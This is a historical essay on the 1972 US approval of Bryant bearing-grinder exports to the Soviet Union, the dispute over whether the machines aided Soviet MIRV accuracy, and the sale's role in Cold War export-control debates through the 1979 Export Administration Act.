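# The 1972 sale of Bryant ball-bearing grinders to the Soviet Union and its use as a warning about export controls

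## What was sold in 1972, and why did Washington approve it?

In August 1972 the US Department of Commerce allowed the Bryant company of Springfield, Vermont, to sell the Soviet Union a large batch of precision grinding machines. The machines finished the rings of miniature ball bearings, which are used in aircraft instruments and other civilian goods, and in the gyroscopes that guide long-range missiles. Less than a year later the Soviet Union began flight-testing missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to send several warheads to separate targets. Critics charged that American machines had made the new weapons possible. People have cited the sale ever since as a warning about dual-use technology, meaning goods or know-how with both civilian and military uses. Government records show fairly clearly how the approval came about, but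 the machines' contribution to Soviet missiles is disputed.

### The bearing and the machine

In a ball bearing, hard steel balls roll between two rings, called races, while a thin metal cage keeps the balls apart. Invention & Technology's *Small Wonder*, a popular history of the device, traces the miniature kind to 1936, when the inventor Winslow Pierce could not get a cracked jewel in his pocket watch replaced and built a ten-ball bearing for it, one-sixteenth of an inch across. In 1940 he founded a company to make such bearings, and some of the first went into the Norden bombsight.

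Miniature bearings are hard to make, especially with the precision that missile guidance requires. Inertial guidance steers a missile with onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers, without outside signals. A gyroscope is only useful if it holds its direction, and uneven bearings disturb it. The tolerances for guidance bearings are about the thickness of a fingerprint, according to Invention & Technology, and below a millionth of an inch the sag of the metal under its own weight starts to matter. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson 1981), a Rand Corporation study of Soviet technology policy, quotes Edwin Speaker, a Defense Intelligence Agency official, who told Congress in 1976 that American makers had to discard about nine in ten bearing sets intended for missile guidance.

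Much of this precision depends on grinding. The maker hardens the rings with heat, then grinds them to size with an abrasive wheel. Bryant's Centalign-B was an internal grinder for miniature bearings, meaning that it ground their inside surfaces. Its manual (Bryant 1962) covers a "race" version and a "bore" version, presumably for the track the balls run in and the hole that takes the shaft. A machine of that name had therefore existed for at least ten years when Washington approved the sale.

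Such bearings did have a civilian market. Gustafson mentions commercial aircraft, and a later Commerce Department study, the *National Security Assessment of the Anti-Friction Bearings Industry*, adds machine-tool spindles and computer disk drives. But a country that makes ordinary bearings cannot easily make very precise ones with the equipment it already has. Company officials told the department that rebuilding a lost capacity for the most precise grades would take at least four years, and the *National Security Assessment* found that most idle machinery for commodity bearings would not readily convert. Export officials therefore worried more about the grinders, which could produce bearings for years, than about shipments of bearings, which would run out.

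### Which company, how many machines, at what price

Most of the public record comes from two documents that do not fully agree. Gustafson's study names Bryant and gives the month. The fullest account of the decision is in *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress. GAO reviewed the licensing files at the request of Senator Jake Garn, but its report names no company because Commerce deleted whatever the export statute protected as confidential. The report also calls the licensee a manufacturer of anti-friction bearings, whereas Bryant built grinding machines and sold them to bearing makers.

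It is a safe inference that GAO is describing Bryant, because the two accounts match. Both concern 1972 Commerce Department licences for equipment to make precision bearings in the Soviet Union. GAO also refers to American "internal grinders", which were Bryant's line of business, and to the revocation of similar licences in 1961, when Bryant lost a large Soviet order. GAO's label for the company looks like a mistake or a result of the deletions.

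Gustafson puts the number of machines at 168 and refers readers to hearings that a House subcommittee held in March and April 1976, which the House Committee on International Relations published as *Export licensing of advanced technology, a review* (1976). Some popular accounts give 45, but that figure is much less well sourced. It goes back to an interview with Antony Sutton, a writer who spent much of his career attacking Western trade with Moscow. It may be the size of the earlier, blocked order attached to the wrong year, but that is a guess.

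The price is less certain. In November 1980 the newspaper *Leningradskaya Pravda*, cited by Gustafson, put it at $75,000 a machine, which would make the cost of 168 machines $12.6 million. The story celebrated Soviet engineers who had built a replacement for the Bryant grinder, so its writer had reason to make the American price look high. He was also describing what Bryant charged in general, not the price in the 1972 contract. The figure is still adequate as a rough order of magnitude. The same newspaper put Soviet spending on machine tools for instrument bearings at 215 million "exchange rubles" between 1971 and 1975, so on these figures the Bryant order was a modest part of the buying programme.

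### How the United States controlled exports

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named destination. The official *Quarterly Report Under Export Control Act* explained that, apart from goods for use in Canada, nothing could leave the United States commercially without a licence from the Commerce Department. Most goods needed only a "general licence", a standing permission that nobody had to apply for. Sensitive goods needed a "validated licence", a formal document for the particular transaction. The Export Control Act of 1949 aimed to stop exports that could make a "significant contribution" to another country's military potential, and most later disputes were about what counted as "significant".

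The Commerce Department issued the licences, the Defense Department judged the military risk, and other agencies gave their views. For each item on the control list, officials asked how likely the buyer was to divert it to military use and whether some check or alteration could remove the danger. Controversial cases needed consensus, which could take long negotiation. From 1969 onward, Congress also wanted the system to promote trade, and Gustafson describes the export laws of the following decade as uneasy compromises between promoting trade and limiting military risk.

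None of this bound foreign companies. To restrict their sales, Washington relied on CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (1949–1994), through which the United States and its allies agreed what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. The allies often wanted a shorter list than the Americans did, and neutral Switzerland and Sweden, which both had strong engineering industries, were not members. This gave rise to the argument from foreign availability, that if the Soviet Union can buy a comparable product from another country, an American company refused permission to sell loses the order without Moscow being deprived of the technology.

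Bearings had raised this problem before CoCom existed. In November 1948 the CIA's *Intelligence Memorandum No. 60* reported that the Soviet Union and its satellites were extremely short of precision bearings and were trying to buy whole production plants in the West. American technical experts had put the bearings in the strictest control class. Washington then moved them down a class but kept the machinery for making them in the strictest one. The experts still considered both as important as before. Washington apparently downgraded the bearings because it saw little prospect of getting Sweden and Switzerland to join a complete embargo.

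### The refusal of 1961

Around 1960 the Soviet Union placed a large order with Bryant for grinders. Commerce licensed exports of this kind but revoked the licences in 1961. According to GAO, it did so because the equipment could produce precision bearings for strategic as well as non-military products.

By then the Senate had taken an interest. Its Internal Security Subcommittee held hearings, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Export of ball bearing machines to Russia* (1961), and on 28 February 1961 it issued a report, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Proposed shipment of ball bearing machines to U.S.S.R* (1961). In October the subcommittee held sessions on how State, Defense and Commerce divided authority over strategic exports, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Export of Strategic Materials to the U.S.S.R. and Other Soviet Bloc Countries* (1961). The senators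 may not have forced the revocation, since GAO does not mention them and Commerce needed little pressure in those years. The State Department favoured more trade with the bloc, while Commerce and Congress generally resisted it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1961-1963, Volume IX Foreign Economic Policy*. The Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the 503d Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that the Commerce Secretary, Luther Hodges, defended his practice of turning down most of the pending applications at a meeting with President Kennedy.

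Bryant stayed in touch with its would-be Soviet customers. If *Leningradskaya Pravda* is to be believed, the company's president toured the Il'ich Machine-Tool Factory in Leningrad, the main Soviet producer of such equipment, in the late 1960s. He left cheerful, telling his hosts that even if he gave them the drawings for every Bryant machine, they would be unable to build one. *Leningradskaya Pravda* also concluded that an American supplier could stop selling to the Soviet Union for political reasons.

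### Denial and reversal in 1972

The second round began much like the first. Around April 1972, about four months before the final approval, the interagency committee that reviewed difficult licences unanimously recommended denial. It did so despite having evidence that several foreign manufacturers offered comparable grinders and knowing that a recent attempt to bring such machines under CoCom control had failed. The recommendation reached the White House just before President Nixon left for Moscow.

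Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev in May was the high point of détente, and trade was part of the deal. The foreword to a Congressional Research Service study (1973) describes the summit as tying diplomacy to economics. GAO found that people in the licensing agencies understood throughout the 1970s that the executive branch wanted to use trade, especially in technology, as a tool of policy toward Moscow. It also found that this understanding strongly influenced their individual judgments.

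The White House never adopted the recommendation to deny the licences. Some time after Nixon's return, the government decided to reconsider them, this time on the ground of foreign availability. The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold both miniature bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. He watched an American and a Swiss internal grinder working side by side, talked at length with a senior plant official, and concluded "without reservation" that the two machines were comparable. The American company seeking the licences and officials of the machine-tool industry's association had reached similar conclusions.

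This evidence was limited. The technician saw for himself, but GAO records only one visit to one plant and mentions no measurements of finished bearings. His main informant worked for a firm with its own sales interests in Moscow, and the Americans who agreed with him stood to gain from approval. GAO's account also omits how many machines the Swiss could supply. Even a Swiss machine as good as Bryant's would have made the American licence requirement pointless only if the Swiss could deliver about 168 of them in a reasonable time.

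The committee already knew in April that comparable machines were available from foreign suppliers. The technician strengthened the evidence, but the main change by August was in how much weight officials gave it.

Commerce then took the Swiss finding to the Defense Department and asked it to agree to the sale, and Defense withdrew its objection. The interagency committee, which had unanimously opposed the licences, met again and, without much discussion, agreed to recommend them. The recommendation went to the White House, and Commerce quickly approved the sale.

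### Did Kissinger overrule the objectors?

Popular accounts often add that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, quashed objections to the sale. This claim, like the figure of 45 machines, goes back to the Sutton interview. It is plausible. Kissinger controlled licences for at least one big Soviet project, the Kama River truck plant. In November 1971 he reminded the Commerce Secretary, Maurice Stans, that applications for Kama must keep coming to the White House for foreign policy reasons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on Stans's trip to Moscow. He was also working on Soviet trade in the month of the approval. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* for 11 August 1972 lists him at a White House meeting whose topics included a gas deal, shipping and the trade negotiations with Moscow.

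The State Department's volume of documents on trade policy for 1969–1972 covers Kissinger's part in Soviet trade in some detail. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the volume lists him under Kama River, refinery technology and a Soviet purchase of gear-making machines, but it has no entry for Bryant, ball bearings or grinders. Such volumes print only a selection of documents, so the missing entries don't rule out that he intervened in the grinder sale.

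GAO does not identify who reopened the case after the summit. It could have been Kissinger, or someone acting on what he was known to want. By GAO's account, Defense dropped its objection before Commerce issued the licences, so the White House did not push the sale through over a standing Pentagon veto. Defense may have been pressured to give way, but no published document settles whether it was.

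### What GAO objected to

GAO found that all the appropriate agencies took part in the review and considered the military risk in detail. The officials who reviewed the case knew that the machines "could, and probably would, significantly alleviate" Soviet military shortages of precision bearings. GAO was working from old files, some of the people involved were unavailable or remembered poorly, and the agencies declined to comment on its draft. Still, the finding rules out the possibility that Washington mistook the grinders for harmless civilian equipment.

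It also makes GAO's first criticism hard to answer. Nixon's stated policy on trade with the Soviet bloc let officials consider foreign availability, except when an export would contribute significantly to the Soviet development, production or use of military hardware. GAO concluded that approving the grinders on the ground of foreign availability was "clearly contrary" to the policy. A defender of the decision could reply that easing a shortage of components is not a significant contribution to military hardware, and the word "significantly" leaves room for that argument. But the bearings were scarce and went into weapons, and if the exception did not cover machines for making them, it is hard to see what dual-use equipment it would have covered.

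The second criticism is that Defense withdrew its objection without addressing whether Switzerland could be persuaded to stop selling such equipment to the Soviet Union. Foreign availability depends partly on policy, since a foreign government can sometimes be persuaded to refuse such sales too, and the United States loses its best argument for asking once it licenses its own. The chances of persuading Switzerland were probably poor. It was outside CoCom, the allies inside CoCom had just failed to agree on controlling these grinders, and American officials had already met Swiss reluctance over bearings in 1948. An approach might have taken months and failed, but Defense withdrew its objection before anyone had found out whether one would work.

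## Did the grinders make Soviet missiles more accurate?

The officials who approved the licences expected the grinders to ease a shortage, but the accusation that made the sale famous is mostly about quality. According to this accusation, finer bearings gave Soviet missiles better gyroscopes, which put the warheads closer to their targets. The physics is sound, but it is much harder to show that Bryant's machines had this effect on the missiles the Soviet Union deployed in the 1970s.

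### From the bearing to the miss

The main part of a missile's gyroscope is a rotor that spins very fast inside pivoted frames called gimbals. The rotor's axis keeps pointing the same way unless a twisting force, called a torque, acts on it. A torque makes the axis turn slowly, at a rate equal to the torque divided by the rotor's angular momentum. This false rotation is called gyroscope drift, and bearings can cause it in two places.

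A gyroscope has bearings in two places, on the rotor's axle and in the gimbals. *Loza. Brief summary of the plant and workers settlement history*, published by the Soviet gyroscope-bearing maker OK-Loza about itself, says the rotor bearings run at 24,000 to 60,000 revolutions a minute for several thousand hours on a single filling of lubricant. If the races are uneven, the rotor vibrates and its centre of mass shifts slightly, and even a tiny offset produces a torque when the missile accelerates. The gimbals have to turn freely as the missile moves around them, and a bearing that sticks passes some of the missile's motion on to the gyroscope.

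During powered flight, the guidance system calculates the missile's velocity by adding up its acceleration along the directions that the gyroscopes hold. If those directions have drifted, the system calculates the wrong velocity and steers the missile slightly off course.

A simplified illustration gives the size of the effect. Take a steady drift w, in radians per second, over a powered flight of T seconds. The direction error grows from zero to wT, so with even acceleration the final velocity is off by the average, wT/2. The sideways miss is then roughly

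(wT/2) × R × sin(range angle)

where R is the Earth's radius and the range angle is the angle, seen from the Earth's centre, between the launch site and the target. Suppose the gyroscope drifts by 0.01 degrees an hour, a rate at which it would need about four years to turn full circle. With 300 seconds of powered flight and a target a quarter of the way round the globe, the miss is about 46 metres. Ten times the drift gives about 460 metres.

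Crews can measure a gyroscope's steady drift before launch, and the missile's computer can subtract it. Imperfect bearings cause drift that varies from one run to the next, which can't be removed this way. Other errors come from the accelerometers, from imperfect knowledge of the Earth's gravity, and from the air the warhead passes through on its way down.

MIRVs make accuracy matter more because their warheads are smaller. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study based on Soviet archives, reports that the R-36, a heavy Soviet missile of the 1960s, carried a single warhead of up to 20 megatons. Its MIRVed successor carried eight warheads of 0.4 or 1 megaton each. The distance at which an explosion can crush a hardened missile silo grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a 0.4-megaton warhead has to land nearly four times closer than a 20-megaton one to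 do the same damage. Accuracy is usually measured by CEP (circular error probable), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. A few hundred metres of CEP matter a great deal against a silo, though hardly at all against a city.

### The accusers' case

According to Gustafson's summary, Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), claimed in the *Washington Post* in February 1976 that the Soviet Union could not have put its new missiles into production without the imported machines. In 1979 Miles Costick, a critic of trade with the Soviet bloc, testified to the House Armed Services Committee, and Jack Vorona, the DIA's assistant vice-director for scientific and technical intelligence, testified to its Senate counterpart. Gustafson cites both for the view that the grinders were making "a distinctive contribution" to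 the Soviet military effort and could well be producing bearings for present and future MIRV guidance systems.

*Exporting U.S. Technology*, an article on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, gives a blunter, popular version of the claim. It says the machines were critical for making bearings that missile guidance requires, and that the Soviet Union imported 164 of them. That number need not contradict Gustafson's 168, since he counts the machines that Washington approved.

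The accusers had considerable evidence. The Soviet Union began flight-testing MIRVed missiles less than a year after the approval. A Leningrad professor later admitted in *Izvestiia* that Soviet-made grinders of the early 1970s were not precise, and another Soviet expert described workers finishing miniature bearings essentially by hand, with inspectors rejecting a high proportion. The armed forces also had first claim on anything scarce. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints a public CIA report in which the agency said it thought this priority was so strong that Washington could seldom trust Soviet promises of purely civilian use.

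Some bearings from Bryant machines therefore quite likely went into weapons. But the testimony Gustafson quotes is an inference from the machines' capability about what they "could very well be producing", and neither Gustafson nor the CIA traces a bearing from a Bryant grinder to a particular missile. Graham's claim, at least in Gustafson's summary, was about production, and the machines could have helped the Soviet Union build more missiles without making each one more accurate.

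### Too late for the first MIRVs

Gustafson reports that by 1981 the intelligence agencies' official view was that the grinders had arrived too late to fill a crucial gap in the development of that missile generation. The dates support this view. According to Podvig, development of the three MIRVed missiles, which the West called the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, began in 1969 and 1970. They entered service in 1974 and 1975. Between August 1972 and the first flight tests, Bryant would have had to build and ship the machines, and a Soviet factory would have had to install them, train its workers and deliver bearings to the gyroscope makers.

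Soviet factories had very little time to put the new grinders to use before the missiles flew in 1973. American makers expected to need four years or more to rebuild lost capacity. The *National Security Assessment of the Anti-Friction Bearings Industry* attributes this to the time needed to order machine tools and test them in place, rearrange the plant, secure steel and train people. Soviet factories already made such bearings and may have needed much less time, but even so, bearings from the new grinders can hardly have been in those missiles.

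Soviet buyers had acquired similar machines from non-American makers before 1972, according to Gustafson. Edwin Speaker, the DIA official who described American rejection rates to Congress, also said that Soviet intercontinental missiles had "reasonably good" gyroscopes and accelerometers before the sale. Bryant's grinders were also not the best on the market, since some American firms had already turned to Japanese ones made by Seiko Seiki.

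The Soviet Union had also run a specialised bearing plant for two decades. Stalin signed the order for it in 1949, after designers of rocket guidance systems found that ordinary factories could not supply good enough bearings. The plant at Loza, near Moscow, met the strictest requirements by selecting the 10 to 20 per cent of parts that were accurate enough. Its output rose from about 1,000 bearings a year in 1959 to 38,000 in 1965, and some went into the first Soviet intercontinental missiles.

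In the early 1970s the plant opened a large new building with modern equipment and began making bearings with deviations of no more than half a micron (0.0005 mm). OK-Loza does not name the makers of that equipment. The date is equally consistent with a delivery from Vermont or from Switzerland.

### Finer bearings, or more of them?

In the United States, about nine bearing sets in ten were rejected, so a better grinder might also help by increasing the number of usable sets. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 sets and 100 of them fall within the tolerance. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the right size, a machine that halves their scatter will raise that number to nearly 200. Gyroscopes built with these bearings will be no more accurate, however, because the tolerance is the same as before.

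The CIA thought the Soviet Union gained mainly by getting precision bearings in large volume sooner than its own development was likely to provide them. *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a secret CIA paper, credited the American grinders with reducing downtime and raising output in missile and industrial uses. The agency thought a few of the machines could make all the bearings that missile designers needed. In the public report that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, it added that those few could equally have come from other countries. It thought even Soviet grinders could probably have produced the required quality, though over a long period and with an abnormally high rejection rate.

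Commerce's technician had found the Swiss and American grinders comparable, but according to the public report, the CIA believed that the foreign machines had lower production rates. If both were right, the main advantage of Bryant's machines was faster production.

It is less clear how much speed mattered to the missile programme. Speaker told Congress that producing enough bearings for the SS-19 alone would take the full capacity of a fairly large national industry, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's "few" machines. He may have been thinking of older, more wasteful equipment, while the CIA was counting machines of Bryant's class. Neither the CIA nor Gustafson gives the number of bearings per missile, so it is difficult to choose between Speaker's claim and the CIA's.

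The timing, at least, is consistent with the claim about quantity. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 10 MIRVed missiles in service in 1974 and 426 in 1978. Guidance factories therefore needed most of their bearings in the years when the new grinders would have been coming into full use.

Making more bearings could also have improved accuracy. A factory with twice as many acceptable sets can keep the better half for missiles and send the rest to less demanding customers. Soviet factories may have done this. If they did, the warheads should have landed closer to their targets.

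### How accurate were the missiles?

The accusation was persuasive largely because people believed that Soviet missiles had become dramatically more accurate. In 1982 the CIA called the improvement marked and thought that Western technology had "almost certainly" speeded it. Podvig later compared the American estimates with figures in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official, which include how far individual test warheads missed their targets.

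| Missiles | Entered service | US estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 1974–75 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Upgraded versions | 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

Soviet missiles reached an accuracy of 220 metres only with models deployed from 1988. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet Union was barely as able to destroy American silos as US intelligence had judged it to be ten years earlier. His figures deserve considerable trust because they come from documents that Soviet planners used, and the planners had no obvious reason to make their own missiles look worse.

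So the missiles that the grinders had supposedly made possible were much less accurate than Americans believed. They were still better than the single-warhead UR-100K of 1971, which had a CEP of 960 metres. How much of such an improvement bearings could explain depends on how much Soviet gyroscopes drifted in the early 1970s, and Podvig has figures only for the total error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If one treats the misses in the drift illustration, as a simplification, as parts of a 650-metre CEP, perfect gyroscopes would reduce it by less than two metres if the existing ones contributed 46 metres, but by nearly a third if they contributed 460.

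The upgraded missiles are more likely to have benefited from the Bryant grinders than the original versions. Work on the upgrades began in 1976, when the grinders could well have been running at full capacity. The agencies that concluded the machines came too late were referring to the development of the original versions. According to Russian sources cited by Podvig, most of the improvements were to the guidance system and the post-boost vehicle, the stage that releases the warheads one by one.

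But other things could also have made the missiles more accurate. According to the CIA, a Soviet agent working in an overseas subsidiary of an American firm passed on aerospace electronics and missile navigation equipment for five years in the 1970s. The embargoed equipment alone was worth almost $25 million, about twice the probable value of the Bryant order, and it came with a huge volume of technical documents. Much of this material was more directly relevant to guidance than the grinders were. By the time the upgraded missiles entered service, the Soviet Union was also building its own bearing machines in quantity.

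### The Il'ich factory catches up

Those machines came mainly from the Il'ich factory in Leningrad, whose equipment and staff Bryant's president had found unthreatening. Gustafson pieces the story together from Soviet newspapers. In the late 1950s the factory tried and failed to develop machine tools with tolerances below a micron, and nobody there tried again for about ten years. Around 1970 officials in Moscow summoned the factory's managers and the head of its design bureau, and in 1971, a year before Washington approved the Bryant sale, they tentatively decided to try again.

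By about 1974 the factory had six machines: two Bryants, two exact copies of them and two of Soviet design. A commission from Moscow tested them on a stock of bearing rings. All six worked, and the Soviet designs kept up with the American ones. The factory built ten more machines by hand in 1975 and 1976, then had to move from prototypes to series production, the stage at which many Soviet inventions stalled. It had made 53 machines by 1977. Another Leningrad plant joined in 1978, and output reached 209 that year and 234 in 1979. The total was roughly 500 machines, about three times the Bryant order, although the Soviet line apparently included other bearing equipment besides internal grinders.

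The journalists who reported all this were celebrating, and they gave too little support for their claim that the new machines worked to closer tolerances than Western ones. They also reported that customers were still waiting for precision bearings when the Soviet machines came into use, and that clearing the backlog took almost two years. This claim is more telling because it is less flattering. The Bryant grinders had evidently not ended the shortage. Since the armed forces came first, most of those still waiting were probably civilian. Gustafson suspects that civilian users, who had been making do with second-rate bearings, were also the main beneficiaries of the foreign machines.

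Soviet engineers may have used the two Bryants in the test as models for their own grinder as well as for comparison. If the Bryants came from the 1972 order, the sale helped the engineers replace imported grinders. But the final design was apparently more than a copy. It used ultrasonic waves to steady the grinding and reduce vibration, and its developers obtained thirteen Soviet patents.

### If Washington had refused

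If the United States alone had refused the sale, it would probably have made little difference to Soviet missile designers. Their suppliers already had some foreign grinders, others were on the market, and the CIA estimated that a few were enough for missile work. Soviet industry as a whole would have waited longer for its bearings, because the alternative grinders were slower and factories would have needed more of them.

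A refusal by every supplier would have hurt the Soviet Union more. But it would have required Switzerland and Japan to agree at a time when CoCom had just failed to control such grinders, and it would have left the Soviet Union with the machines it already had. The missile programme could have reserved those machines for itself and made the remaining bearings on Soviet ones, with a lot of waste. Makers of civilian instruments would then have had too few bearings. If Speaker was right about how much capacity the SS-19 needed, the deployment of new missiles might also have slowed. That would have benefited the United States militarily, even if each missile deployed was just as accurate.

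The benefit would have lasted until Soviet factories could supply their own machines, and it is unclear whether a refusal would have made them do so sooner. The head of the Il'ich design bureau recalled that in the early 1970s they could not risk giving up imports while they had no machines of their own. A complete cut-off would have removed the option of importing. But Washington had refused to allow the sale of Bryant's grinders in 1961, and the Il'ich factory made no serious attempt to replace them for most of the decade. GAO found that American officials still believed in 1972 that the Soviet military was short of precision bearings.

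However, the Soviet project was already under way by August 1972, and it reached series production about five years later. A reasonable guess is therefore that a complete embargo could have made bearings scarcer for five years. That period might have been longer if Soviet engineers had had no Bryant grinder to copy, or shorter if the embargo had frightened the Soviet government into spending more.

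## How did the sale become a standard example in Cold War export control debates?

On 26 February 1976, three and a half years after the approval, the *Washington Post* brought the accusation to a wide audience. Dan Morgan's story, which Gustafson cites, ran on page A3 under the headline "U.S. Reportedly Sold Soviets Means to Make MIRV Part" and included General Graham's claim about the new Soviet missiles.

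The story appeared when the policy behind the sale was already in trouble. US–Soviet commercial relations had deteriorated in 1974 and 1975, and Congress was watching the licensing system more closely. In a White House memorandum, *Enrolled Bill S. 3792 Export Administration Amendments of 1974*, Cole (1974) told President Ford that the new amendments required the Secretary of Defense to review proposed exports to communist countries. The amendments also extended the government's licensing authority only until 30 September 1976, so Congress would have to revisit the law that year.

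Hearings on the licensing of advanced technology opened on 11 March, two weeks after the *Post* story, before a House subcommittee chaired by Jonathan Bingham. The story may have sharpened the members' interest, but the expiring law was reason enough to hold the hearings. Much of the evidence against the accusation also came out there, and Gustafson cites the hearings for the earlier Soviet purchases of foreign grinders and for the Japanese competition. The CIA testified about its part in licensing in closed session on the last day, 12 April, according to *CIA's Role in Export Controls* (Cary, 1976), a letter from the agency's legislative counsel.

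### The Bucy report

Advisers to the Pentagon had already reached conclusions about export controls. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the task force. It is dated 4 February, three weeks before the *Post* story, and is based on studies of airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics that the task force finished the previous August. It was therefore not a response to the row over the grinders, although the two soon became part of the same debate.

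The task force argued that Washington should worry most about design and manufacturing know-how. A government cannot take back know-how once it has been exported, and the buyer can use it to make further advances. A finished product reveals much less, because engineers who take one apart can rarely work out how it was made.

To put this into practice, the task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. At the top were turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, and licences that come with extensive teaching; trade exhibits were at the bottom. The task force argued that Washington should control a deal more tightly the more actively the seller taught the buyer, and that in exchange it could stop controlling many ordinary products. The task force wanted to protect American lead time, the number of years by which the United States was ahead, and accepted that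 some technology would get through.

### Is a grinder know-how or a product?

The Bucy report's list of priorities placed "keystone" manufacturing, inspection and test equipment directly after packages of know-how, and this category covered machines such as grinders. A keystone machine completes a production line. If a factory can do every other step with general-purpose equipment, the one special machine it lacks matters far more than its price suggests. The buyer does not learn to design anything from such a machine, but the task force thought it could be the only way for a country with developed industry to increase output of a product quickly. The CIA later described the Soviet gain from the grinders in much the same way.

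The Centalign-B's status as a keystone is debatable. It mechanised work that Soviet factories had been doing largely by hand, which supports calling it one. But the Il'ich factory had to develop a whole range of machines for instrument bearings when it set out to replace imports, so the Centalign-B, an internal grinder, was probably not the only special machine on the line. The ranking of transfers doesn't settle the question either, because it places processing equipment sold without know-how above ordinary products but well below equipment sold with know-how.

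The task force's rule on lead time further weakens the case against the sale. The task force advised refusing a technology that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer, but it let officials approve an evolutionary one. Bryant had been making a Centalign-B for at least ten years, and Soviet factories already had comparable foreign grinders. For an evolutionary advance, officials were supposed to weigh the buyer's immediate gain against how soon the buyer would get there anyway. Officials had argued over much the same question in 1972, and the Bucy report does not say which side should have won.

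The report clearly advised against relying on promises of civilian use to keep manufacturing equipment out of military work. An inspector might notice if a computer were running the wrong programs, but a grinder that makes bearings for aircraft instruments can make them for missiles without anyone altering or moving it.

### From the Pentagon to the 1979 Act

The Defense Department set out to turn the Bucy report into a list of "critical technologies". By January 1979 it had named fifteen broad fields, including guidance and control. Fasick (1979), a GAO official, warned a House subcommittee in *Administration of Export Controls* that the department might be promising more than it could deliver. Fasick also summarised the Bucy report as favouring control of know-how "as opposed to the products of technology". This summary fairly described the report's main message but left out the keystone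 machines, the part of the report most relevant to Bryant.

The House accepted the final text of the Export Administration Act on 28 September 1979 by 321 to 19, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 96th Congress > House > Vote 475* (1979). The Act kept the old test of a "significant contribution" to another country's military potential. Gustafson writes that it also called for a new procedure to control classes of critical technology instead of individual items.

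The grinders were part of the discussion in Congress that year. Miles Costick's testimony about them to the House Armed Services Committee was reported in June, more than three months before the vote. In November, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), which two congressional committees had requested, cited the Kama River truck plant, a drill-bit plant from the Dresser company and "the Bryant grinder case" as licensing decisions that had drawn intense criticism in retrospect. The passage does not explain the Bryant case, which suggests that people in Washington already knew about it.

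The sale's influence on the Act itself is harder to show. The idea of critical technologies came from the Bucy report, which did not study bearings. The sale probably helped persuade people that the old system let sensitive technology through, but it was one example among several, and the new system was not designed around it.

### Rival lessons

Advocates of tighter controls concluded from the sale that détente had made the US government careless. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* argued that the United States had relaxed both its export laws and their administration in the 1970s to encourage trade with the Soviet bloc. The grinder sale supports this, since officials unanimously opposed the licences before the Moscow summit and agreed to them afterwards. The invasion of Afghanistan then made such criticism much more persuasive. On 4 January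 1980 President Carter suspended the licensing of high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc while his government reviewed its policy.

Exporters and their allies could draw the opposite lesson from the sale, since comparable grinders were available from other countries. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the licensing system, made the same argument about machine tools and computers generally, because American firms no longer had a monopoly on them. Gustafson's trade figures supported this argument: in 1979 the United States sold the Soviet Union $183 million of high technology, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan together sold it in advanced machinery. But the argument is a stronger objection to unilateral controls than to controls in general, because it depends on the assumption, which officials also made in 1972, that other suppliers would not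 change their behaviour.

Gustafson thought both sides focused too much on the machine and too little on the buyer. He argued that a transfer has lasting consequences only if the receiving country can absorb the technology, spread it beyond a few showcase factories and develop it further. The Soviet Union did this well in a few favoured fields, above all military ones, and he saw a clear case for controls there. It did this badly in most of the industries that imported heavily, where its own planning system held it back more than any Western embargo could.

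The Bryant case illustrates Gustafson's argument, though not in a reassuring way. He considered the short-term Soviet gain from the imported machines "at best passing" and thought it more important that the Il'ich factory now claimed to match them. He attributed that success mainly to sustained political attention, extra money and cooperation with research institutes, with the imports playing a smaller part. This means that Soviet industry could absorb bearing technology once its leaders cared enough. Gustafson was generally not worried about sales of finished equipment to backward industries, but he made an exception for equipment that relieved a bottleneck in military production, as the grinders may well have done.

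Gustafson also admitted that officials could not use his test to decide individual licences. They would have to predict, industry by industry, how well Soviet managers would use what they bought, and nobody knew enough to do that. He instead used the argument to warn against widening the controls. The Pentagon's first published list of critical technologies, in October 1980, included items as broad as polymeric materials and videodisk recording, and he thought that even the whole Commerce Department could not have administered controls on everything on the list.

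### Ignorance or policy?

GAO's 1983 report gives little support to the idea that Washington approved the sale because it failed to understand the machines, in which case better control lists and more engineers would have been a sensible remedy. Senator Garn had asked about nine controversial export decisions. GAO published its findings on eight, leaving out one that the Justice Department was reviewing for possible prosecution. It found that in seven of the eight, officials had recognised and discussed the military risk before approving the export.

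The exception was a 1970 licence for seismic equipment used in oil exploration. The equipment contained array processors, fast computing devices that could also help find submarines, and none of the reviewing officials noticed. In the other cases the outcome depended more on what the government wanted from Moscow. President Nixon refused three times to license gear-cutting machines for Soviet vehicle factories, then approved 311 of them in May 1971. In between, Defense officials discussed using the licences to get Soviet help with American prisoners in Vietnam.

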